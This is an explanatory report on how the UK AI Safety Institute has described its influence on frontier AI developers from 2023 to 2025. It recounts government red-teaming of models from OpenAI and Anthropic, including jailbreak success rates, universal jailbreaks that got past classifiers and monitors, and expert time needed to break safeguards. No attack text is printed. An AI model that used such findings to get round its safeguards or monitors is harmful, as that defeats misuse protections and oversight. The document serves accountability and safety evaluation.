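# How the UK AI Safety Institute has described its influence on frontier AI companies

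## 2023 to early 2024: a new team, promised access and the first tests

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. They want to know, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, and whether people could lose control of it. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily share their models with the institute, sometimes before public release.

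Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, created the body in April 2023. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a working title that lasted until September. Sunak and Donelan chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic.

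The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, when Sunak made it permanent. It has been the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*; ministers wanted the new name to stress security. The body started in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. Hogarth reported jointly to those ministers and the prime minister.

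### No power to compel

No law requires a developer to show the institute anything, and ministers designed it that way. They wrote in the policy paper that founded the permanent body, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that it "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any release decision. The institute's tests would not be pass/fail, and a poor result would not block a release.

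This was still the position in late 2026. The technology-law society SCL reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* that a later government had promised to give the institute a basis in statute, but the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), warning that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". By then ministers had tabled a clause, still only a proposal, that would let the government inspect AI companies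 and test their products, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

A body without powers can still have influence, but only by persuasion. Outsiders find that kind of influence harder to see than the effect of a fine or a ban, so it matters what exactly the institute claims.

### Five kinds of claim

The weakest kind of claim is that a developer gave access to a model or promised to. Sunak (2023) made the first one in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023, when he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models. A stronger claim is that the institute ran an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections hold. Hogarth (2024) made this kind of claim in *AI Safety Institute*, announcing that his team had begun testing models before their release.

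A finding is a problem that the testers report. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that users could break a language model's safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing it, "immediately" and with basic prompting. A change claim is a claim that a developer then fixed something. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a general one in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describing work with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

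The strongest claim of influence is that a developer changed, delayed or stopped a release because of what the institute found. An example would be a company's statement that it had held a model back for a month after seeing the institute's results. Hogarth made no such claim in his first three reports. Even in October 2026, ministers could only ask developers to hold back a release. Narayan told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

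Showing that the institute had access to a model, or found a problem in it, does not establish that its work led the developer to change the model. A developer can hand over a model too late for anyone to test it properly, or read a finding and leave the model as it was. Even a fix that follows a finding may have other causes, since developers test their own models and invite other outsiders to test them. For instance, the non-profit ARC Evals (now METR) had examined systems from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and before the institute had tested anything.

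### What the progress reports counted

Hogarth published three progress reports in the institute's first eight months. "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," he wrote in the second. Like those updates, the reports are short and list many new hires. Their claims are grouped by kind below.

| | 7 September 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 5 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's combined frontier AI experience | over 50 years | 150 years | 168 years |
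| Partner organisations | a first group, no total | 11 | over 20 |
| Access | three developers have promised "deep model access" | work to secure the access continues | nine companies have agreed to testing with governments |
| Testing | none | demonstrations ready for the Bletchley summit | pre-deployment testing has begun |
| Finding, change or decision | none | none | none |

The first two rows, which take up most of the text, are not about developers. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later, the team's combined experience was over 50 years. In the first report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth offered this figure tentatively ("If this is our metric for state capacity"). In the second (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), he recalled it as a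 promise to "hold ourselves accountable for progress" by tracking the team's years of experience. In the third, it was "our core KPI", or key performance indicator.

This was a sensible thing to count for a body a few weeks old. Hogarth described hiring as the hardest challenge he had faced, because the government could not match the pay at AI companies, and a team that cannot run tests will not influence anyone. But the number measures only capacity. It rises when a researcher joins or when 23 researchers stay in their jobs for a year, whether or not they test anything. If every developer had withdrawn its models in January 2024, the KPI would still have been 168. A measure of effect would have had to count things like models received before release, days allowed for testing, or problems that developers fixed as a result.

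The partner count has the same limit, because the partners were not developers sharing their models. They were mostly outside specialists who helped the institute build its tests: the security firm Trail of Bits, the research non-profit RAND, and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems.

### The access promised in June 2023

Sunak devoted one sentence of his speech to the promise of access. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what the three companies had pledged to share.

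The official wording then changed. Sunak had said "early or priority access". In September Hogarth wrote that the same companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be "constrained in their ability to work on model evaluations". Unlike early access, which is about timing, deep access is about what testers can do with a model once they have it, such as retraining it or examining its internal workings. A company can easily grant one without the other. In October the phrase became "early and deeper access", and Hogarth added that his team had been working with the companies since June "to secure this world first model access". More than four months after the speech, the institute was therefore still negotiating for at least part of what Sunak had announced.

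The companies had pledged access to the taskforce, and that pledge did not automatically pass to the permanent institute. In its founding paper for the institute, published in November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote only that it would "seek" the same access. It also mentioned processes, still in development, for companies to respond to the institute's results by "taking action where governments identify potential risks". This plan is the closest the paper comes to a claim about change.

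### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The document the institute has relied on most is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is a chair's statement, in which the host of a meeting publishes a summary of what the participants said, and it did not legally bind the companies.

The text lists ten corporate names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth's later figure of nine companies presumably treats the two Google names as one. The companies, ten countries and the European Union "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that someone should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition"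 to put the session's outcomes into practice. They also welcomed the creation of the institute. But no company committed to giving the institute a particular model by a particular date, and the text does not specify how deep access should go or what happens if a company declines.

The governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies on the list are American, so this wording gave the US government first responsibility for their models, which further weakened the British position. Another sentence preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where the models are only used, and the UK's claim to test American models rested largely on that sentence.

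Official summaries were firmer than the text. On the day, the UK government (2023) announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". On 5 February 2024 Hogarth wrote that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Four days later, in its paper on evaluations, the AI Safety Institute returned to the more cautious and accurate wording of the original, in which countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating". The companies had publicly accepted a principle that the institute could later remind them of, but whether they honoured it was soon disputed.

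### The endorsements

Hogarth's third report also includes compliments from people at four AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was "excited to see the UK launch the AI Safety Institute", Sam Altman of OpenAI thought it "poised to make important contributions", and Brad Smith of Microsoft said his company was "committed to supporting" it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, hoped it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations".

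The first three of these come from the UK government's launch announcement of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute had not yet reported testing any unreleased models, and LeCun's remark is about studies it was "poised to conduct". Hogarth said at the launch that such support was "an important validation of the work we'll be carrying out", but "validation" is an odd word for support given before the work was done.

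The quotations show that company leaders were willing to back the institute in public. That support matters to an institute that depends on goodwill, and a chief executive who has praised it by name may find it a little more awkward to refuse a request for access. But praise at a launch is easy to give, even for a company that never shares a model. To show that the institute had influenced it, a developer would have to describe a particular test and what the company did as a result.

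### The first tests, and who decides on release

On 5 February 2024, Hogarth wrote, "We have started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies," meaning evaluation before the models' public release. This was the first claim that the promised access had led to testing. Hogarth did not name any company or model, or say how long before release the testers got access or what they found, so readers at the time had to take the claim on trust.

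The institute's paper of 9 February, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, gives more detail about its methods. Testers would start with automated question sets, which are broad but shallow, and use the results to direct red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat a model's protections. They also planned to study how much a model helps a person with a harmful task compared with a web search, and to test AI agents that act with little supervision. With about two dozen researchers, the institute could not examine every release, so it would choose models by estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

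The institute described its role modestly. It called itself "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight", and wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and said it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it evaluated. These terms prevent a developer from presenting a test as official approval, and protect the institute from blame if a model it has tested later causes harm. They also mean that any decision to hold a model back is formally the developer's own, and outsiders will learn of the institute's part in it only if the institute or the developer chooses to tell them. The institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming the tests, and planned to publish only a selection of results.

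The paper does contain findings, mostly from research for the Bletchley summit. In a study with Trail of Bits, experts judged that existing models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks in a cyber-attack. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute warned that the summit demonstrations were not meant as "robust evaluations research", and the Trail of Bits study concerned models already on the market. These results therefore show little about what privileged access had made possible.

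The finding most directly relevant to developers came from work on safeguards with the British firm Faculty AI. Basic prompting was enough to get a model to help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals, took "just a couple of hours" and were within reach of fairly unskilled people. In some cases, harmful requests did not trigger the safeguards. The institute did not identify the model or its developer, or report whether anyone had fixed the weakness.

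## 2024: published results, the Inspect software and the first-year review

Hogarth's next update, the *Fourth progress report* (2024) from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), appeared on 20 May 2024, in the week of the AI Seoul Summit. He had previously added up his team's years of experience, but this time he listed products. "First, we built state capacity," he wrote, "and now we ship." The products were test results, the evaluation software Inspect, and an international review of the science of AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

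The test results came from models that were already public, so the institute needed no special access. Staff found that the models could provide some knowledge with both good and harmful uses, that they performed poorly in other areas, and that even basic jailbreaks bypassed their safeguards.

Hogarth wrote only briefly about unreleased models, saying that the institute had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and would share more in due course. His only example was a test of "a frontier model", which the Chancellor had mentioned in the spring Budget, whereas in February he had written of testing "models", in the plural. "Engagement" is also vague, since it could describe a company still negotiating terms that had not handed anything over.

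### Which companies had given early access

A month before Hogarth's update, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, and Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Hogarth's single example is consistent with Politico's report.

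The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed the matter in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. The committee had no independent evidence about access and relied on Politico's reporting, so it concluded only that the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission if the reports were true. It also noted that Donelan, questioned in the Commons in April, had not confirmed which models the institute would test before release.

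The committee asked the government which unreleased models the institute had tested, what it had found, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change. It also asked ministers to name any company that had refused access, a demand that Greg Clark, the committee's chair, repeated in a press release carried by WiredGov. Full answers would have shown whether the institute's tests had led to changes, which its publications so far could not show.

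The department did not respond when a reporter asked whether it had tested all the models it had been promised, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. After a general election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new Labour government's reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after asking its questions. Ministers responded to each of the committee's 62 recommendations, according to a summary by Whittaker for the law firm Burges Salmon. Wiggin, another law firm, noted that the government was still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after release. The companies had endorsed such testing at Bletchley 14 months earlier.

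In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Access improved during 2024. In June, Anthropic announced that the institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that month, an analyst quoted the announcement but guessed that the institute had received only "maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The analyst pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety features. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence for the guess, but an account of what the institute's testers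 needed, which the institute published four months later, gives it some support.

### What the testers needed

The AI Safety Institute published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* on 24 October 2024. By then it had carried out "several" pre-deployment tests. Its staff considered the science "too nascent" for any outside test to certify a model as safe, but they thought tests were useful for checking companies' claims, warning governments, and helping developers make their systems safer.

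On the last of these, they wrote that developers "could improve their model safeguards following feedback" on particular attacks. The staff did not say that any developer had done so, although the tests they had already run might have provided an example. Confidentiality may explain the omission. The institute gave a code name to each main company and another to each pre-deployment test, and restricted information about a test to a named list of people.

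The staff also explained how long a proper test takes. They were piloting a system in which a worrying or surprising result triggers a more thorough examination:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailor the tests to the model, devise new attacks, and bring in some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
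| Elevated | Carry out full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

By these figures, testing a model at every tier would take well over a month. The staff called the system their "ideal end state" and said they worked to tight deadlines. To save time, they designed their experiments and outlined the report before they received a model.

Their list of what testers need begins with a helpful-only model, a version without the usual refusals. A tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model has a dangerous skill. They also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). They asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, including the results of internal tests, and for enough time to report back before release. They wanted guarantees that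 the company would not log their questions, because a developer that can read a test can prepare a model for it.

The staff did not say which companies had provided what, but the list suggests that some developers were not yet providing everything on it. More than a year earlier, Hogarth had written that three companies had "already committed" to deep access, yet his colleagues were still explaining why testers needed it. Lack of time seems to have been a particular problem. The staff were considering doing most of their work on "proxy" models, which are similar to the model due for release but available sooner, though they admitted that nobody yet knew how similar a proxy had to be.

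### Two tests with the American institute

Within weeks, the institute published its first detailed results from testing models before their release. It had tested two models jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Anthropic released the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the results followed on 18 December.

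The two exercises had much the same design. Each institute ran its own tests during a "limited period" of access, as US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes it. Staff tried out their tests on practice tasks, fixed problems, ran the full set, and gave the developer their initial findings before release. Both exercises covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards.

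The testers compared Sonnet with its own previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they used o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Sonnet. These are the main scores:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
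| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

"Apprentice" here means someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. Neither model was dramatically more capable than those already on the market. The clearest advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. Only the American biology results are public, because the British institute chose not to publish its own.

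Small differences in the table mean little. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted 13 apprentice-level tasks in the technical report on o1, so each task is worth almost eight percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the November results and 46% in the December ones. The o1 report inconsistently lists o1's own score as 46% in the overview and 36% in the detailed results. The testers had also received an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools, and they wrote that they lacked the time to estimate the upper limit of its abilities.

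The safeguards results are more informative about influence, because the institute had already built a jailbreak for an earlier model from the same developer, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreak was based on a publicly known method. In the technical report on the upgraded model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe trying it again unchanged. On a public set of harmful requests, it worked on 98.7% of single attempts against the June model and 77.8% against the new one. Given five attempts, it succeeded on 97.8% of the requests against the new model. The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less capable, as its score on hard science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. Another simple attack, aimed at Sonnet working as an agent, raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

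The testers cautioned against reading the fall from 98.7% to 77.8% as a sign that Anthropic had strengthened the model after the June test, since a jailbreak usually works best on the model it was designed for. The new model was more vulnerable than its predecessor to one public attack method and less vulnerable to another. The testers concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. If the institute had told Anthropic about its jailbreak in the summer, Anthropic had not fixed the weakness by October.

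Neither joint report identifies any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the tests. Both carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The version of o1 that OpenAI released had protections that the tested version lacked, but the testers described these as measures OpenAI was going to add anyway.

The companies' own documents add little. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* confirmed the joint test in one sentence, as part of the company's "continued effort to partner with external experts", and then mentioned a separate assessment by METR. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) used almost the same phrase and noted that the results were "not included in this report". Both companies confirmed access and testing, but in these passages neither credited the institute with a change to its model.

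The tests were also unusual in being public. Raconteur, a business magazine, still counted only these two detailed evaluations when it covered the institute after its name changed in 2025.

### Inspect and its users

Inspect requires no access to unreleased models, and the institute has been freer to talk about it. A tester uses it to give a model a task, let the model work through several steps with tools such as a command line, and score the result, often by having another model grade the answers. Inspect keeps detailed logs, so another team can repeat the test or run it on a competing model. In May 2024, the institute made Inspect free for anyone to use. Hogarth said he was "not sure how common it is for governments to ship open-source software".

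*Our First Year*, by the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said that by November 2024 "other governments and some of the leading AI developers" were using Inspect. In the o1 exercise, the American testers adapted their cybersecurity challenges to run on Inspect, which confirms the claim about governments. Ilott and Leung did not say which developers were using it.

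The institute published a fuller account in June 2026, when it released a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reported that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code and that a companion collection held more than 200 ready-made evaluations. It also reported that Apollo Research had abandoned its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". Mischa Spiegelmock of METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations and said the organisation had built its own platform on top of it.

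This is good evidence that Inspect is useful, since both organisations had the expertise to build alternatives. But neither is a frontier developer, and the institute named no frontier developer as a user in 2026 either. The institute may still influence developers indirectly through METR, which assesses models for companies, as it did for Anthropic in 2024. A developer may therefore learn about its own model from a test run on Inspect.

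A frontier developer could adopt Inspect for all its internal tests and still release the model it had planned, on the planned date. But shared software can change how testers work. If a company and the institute write their tests in the same format, they can exchange them and compare results more easily, which matters when a test before release has to fit into a week or two.

### The first-year review

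Ilott and Leung published *Our First Year* on 13 November 2024, six days before the Sonnet results came out. Their headline figure was 16 models evaluated. They did not separate models tested before release from those already public, so the figure measures how much testing the institute did, not how much early access it had. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. Two of the three companies that Politico had reported in April as withholding models were therefore cooperating by November. The third, Meta, was not named, though Ilott and Leung wrote that the named companies were only "among" those involved.

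They kept to the modest role the institute had claimed in February, writing, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." In their account, governments were the main users of the results, which gave them an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

Ilott and Leung also explained that the institute could not publish all its results, because many contained sensitive material. The institute may have achieved more than it could show, since the most alarming findings are the ones a developer is most likely to act on and the institute is most likely to keep secret. But outsiders cannot check this, and Ilott and Leung did not claim any specific unpublished achievements.

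They claimed an effect on companies only through diplomacy. "At the summit in Seoul, we secured commitments from 16 AI companies," they wrote, referring to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. According to Computer Weekly, the companies agreed to assess their models' risks throughout development and use, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

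That last promise directly concerns release decisions, and it came closer to the strongest kind of influence than anything in the institute's test results. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds. It is also hard to tell how much credit the institute deserves, because the British and South Korean governments hosted the summit together. Bengio welcomed the commitments as an important step but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

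The companies' later conduct gave him some support. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that other signatories also seemed to be retreating. Meta had published a similarly thin document for Llama 4, and OpenAI had decided against a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing it was "not a frontier model". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute, but according to the summary of TIME's reporting in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, it had not done so before release. In 2024, Politico had credited only Google DeepMind with giving early access.

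## 2025: the new name and the claim to have helped fix safeguards

Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that, as of January 2025, the institute had "not yet proved" that it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. The institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

Perrigo also explained why the access that Sunak announced in 2023 had taken so long to settle. British officials had asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. "We want to preserve our relationships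 with labs," Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told Perrigo.

The institute took a new name in 2025, and in September companies gave the first detailed accounts of what they had changed. By the end of the year, the institute's director had written that it had "helped fix critical vulnerabilities".

### The new name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias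 through other programmes. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the closer ties with defence, and its staff warned that frontier models had security weaknesses of their own.

Little changed in practice for developers. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. The joint tests of 2024 support both statements, since those tests already excluded bias.

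In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also reassured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, and that existing safeguards were not sufficient. He proposed to understand the risks better and "work with companies to address them".

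The institute changed how it described its usefulness more than it changed its remit. In 2024 Ilott and Leung had presented governments as the main users of its results. The mission in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade body techUK dates to 6 May in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), was still to equip governments with scientific understanding. But in a post recruiting researchers, the UK AI Security Institute described work that went beyond assessing risks to "actively improve safety and security measures". By September it was describing its work on safeguards as having two equal purposes, informing governments and helping leading developers strengthen their systems.

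### What OpenAI reported

The UK AI Security Institute's own account of that help, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is four short paragraphs long. In it, the institute thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' own posts, both dated 12 September 2025. It did not describe any flaws or fixes, so anyone who wants to check the claim has to rely on the companies.

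OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the more specific of the two. From May, the institute's staff attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across most harmful requests in a field.

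OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal policy on biological content. It let them read the written reasoning of its monitors, separate models that check conversations for dangerous material. It also switched off individual protections, including account bans, so the testers could probe the rest. This access covered much of what the institute had asked developers for in October 2024, though OpenAI did not mention letting the testers fine-tune a model.

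The institute attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The two teams met roughly once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Over that time the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to further train its classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and forbidden). OpenAI also kept the institute's universal jailbreaks to test later versions of its monitors.

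According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the full system had been "substantially strengthened" by the end. The evidence was that developing a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so an ordinary user who tried it would probably lose their account before succeeding. The institute did not repeat this judgement in its own post, but it directed readers to OpenAI's, which suggests that it did not object to the wording.

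### The evidence in two system cards

OpenAI had already described parts of this work in its system cards, the documents where developers report how they tested a model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, and the GPT-5 card followed in August. The cards give some idea of what the institute added, because OpenAI also reported what other outside testers found.

| | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 |
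|---|---|---|
| What the institute found | 7 universal attacks, over four rounds | Several jailbreaks of the model's own refusals, one of which also beat every other layer of protection |
| State of the fixes at release | All 7 patched, with further testing to follow | Patch for the complete bypass still under way |
| What the research group FAR.AI found | 3 partial weaknesses in 40 hours | No complete bypass with high-quality answers in 80 hours |
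| What hired biology experts found | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful detail, which the monitor would have blocked |

The July card was the best public evidence up to that point that the institute had changed anything at a developer. OpenAI gave the number of flaws, reported patching all of them, and credited the institute by name with helping it to "efficiently improve our safeguards". Nothing comparable had followed the 2024 tests. In those tests, an old jailbreak still worked on most single attempts against the next version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

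The evidence in the August card is more mixed. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI did not test them again before release. The institute found a way past every layer of safeguards only weeks after OpenAI had patched the previous seven attacks. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished patching the new attack, reasoning that anyone developing such an attack would trigger enough warnings to be banned.

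That finding is also the strongest sign that the institute contributed something OpenAI would not have got elsewhere. Neither the biology experts nor FAR.AI produced an equivalent, and neither did contestants on a public platform run by the security firm Gray Swan, despite making 28,367 attempts. The comparison makes the institute look somewhat better than it should, because its staff had worked for months and could read the monitors' reasoning, which OpenAI does not report offering to the others. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for a criminal without such access to find.

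### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's work with the two governments centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters for detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. British and American testers attacked several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the testers models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores. At critical times the teams were in touch daily.

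Anthropic listed five kinds of weakness. It had patched one group, improved its detection systems in response to others, and was still using the most recent universal jailbreak to make improvements. Its largest claim was that the discovery of a jailbreak its standard detection had missed led it not only to patch that attack but to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" against the whole class of attacks.

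A redesign is a bigger change than a patch and is harder to explain as routine maintenance. But Anthropic gave no date for the redesign and no before-and-after figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much stronger the new design was.

### Who found what, and who benefits

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American institute, prompted one of the repairs in OpenAI's post, rather than the UK institute. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

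In Anthropic's case, outsiders cannot separate the British and American contributions, because the company referred throughout to "government red-teamers" and did not say which government found which weakness. The redesign may have followed a British discovery, an American one or joint work. Each government could therefore put its own staff first, and the American one did. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US standards agency NIST attributed the improvements to "CAISI's research and evaluations", completed in partnership with the British institute.

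Both companies also had something to gain, because a government that has attacked a product for months and then called it stronger is a useful reference. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of the work. Still, the September accounts are better evidence than the compliments of 2023, because each company admitted that outsiders had repeatedly broken its defences, and because OpenAI had published much of the same information weeks earlier in its system cards, which described its products rather than the partnership.

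Neither company reported delaying, restricting or cancelling a release. OpenAI said it had set up the biological work as a continuing collaboration "rather than tying this to an individual launch". This gives testers time to learn a system well, and OpenAI considered it more valuable than one-off tests before release. It also means that when testers get a bad result, no one has to decide then whether a launch goes ahead.

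### The 40-fold figure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, summarised two years of testing. It reported that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for one model as for another released six months earlier, which looks like a direct measure of better safeguards.

Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, and the institute measured how long the expert worked to find a single attack that succeeded on a high proportion of requests. For the older model, labelled Model A in the charts of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert needed 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. That attack worked 98% of the time. For Model B, the expert needed more than seven hours and a new, complex attack, which worked 89% of the time.

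The figure compares two unnamed models, and the institute did not say whether the same company had made them. The UK government nevertheless announced a 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which sounds like a general trend. The summary in MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) gave the interval as two years instead of six months.

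Comparing a different pair of models would have given a very different number. The charts also include a recent model, from another comparison, that an expert broke in 30 minutes on the same kind of request. Comparing that model with Model A would have shown a threefold rise in the time needed. An expert took five hours to break one well-defended model on biological requests, but 10 minutes on another kind of request. The institute acknowledged that progress had been uneven, and it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, much as Kyle had said in February.

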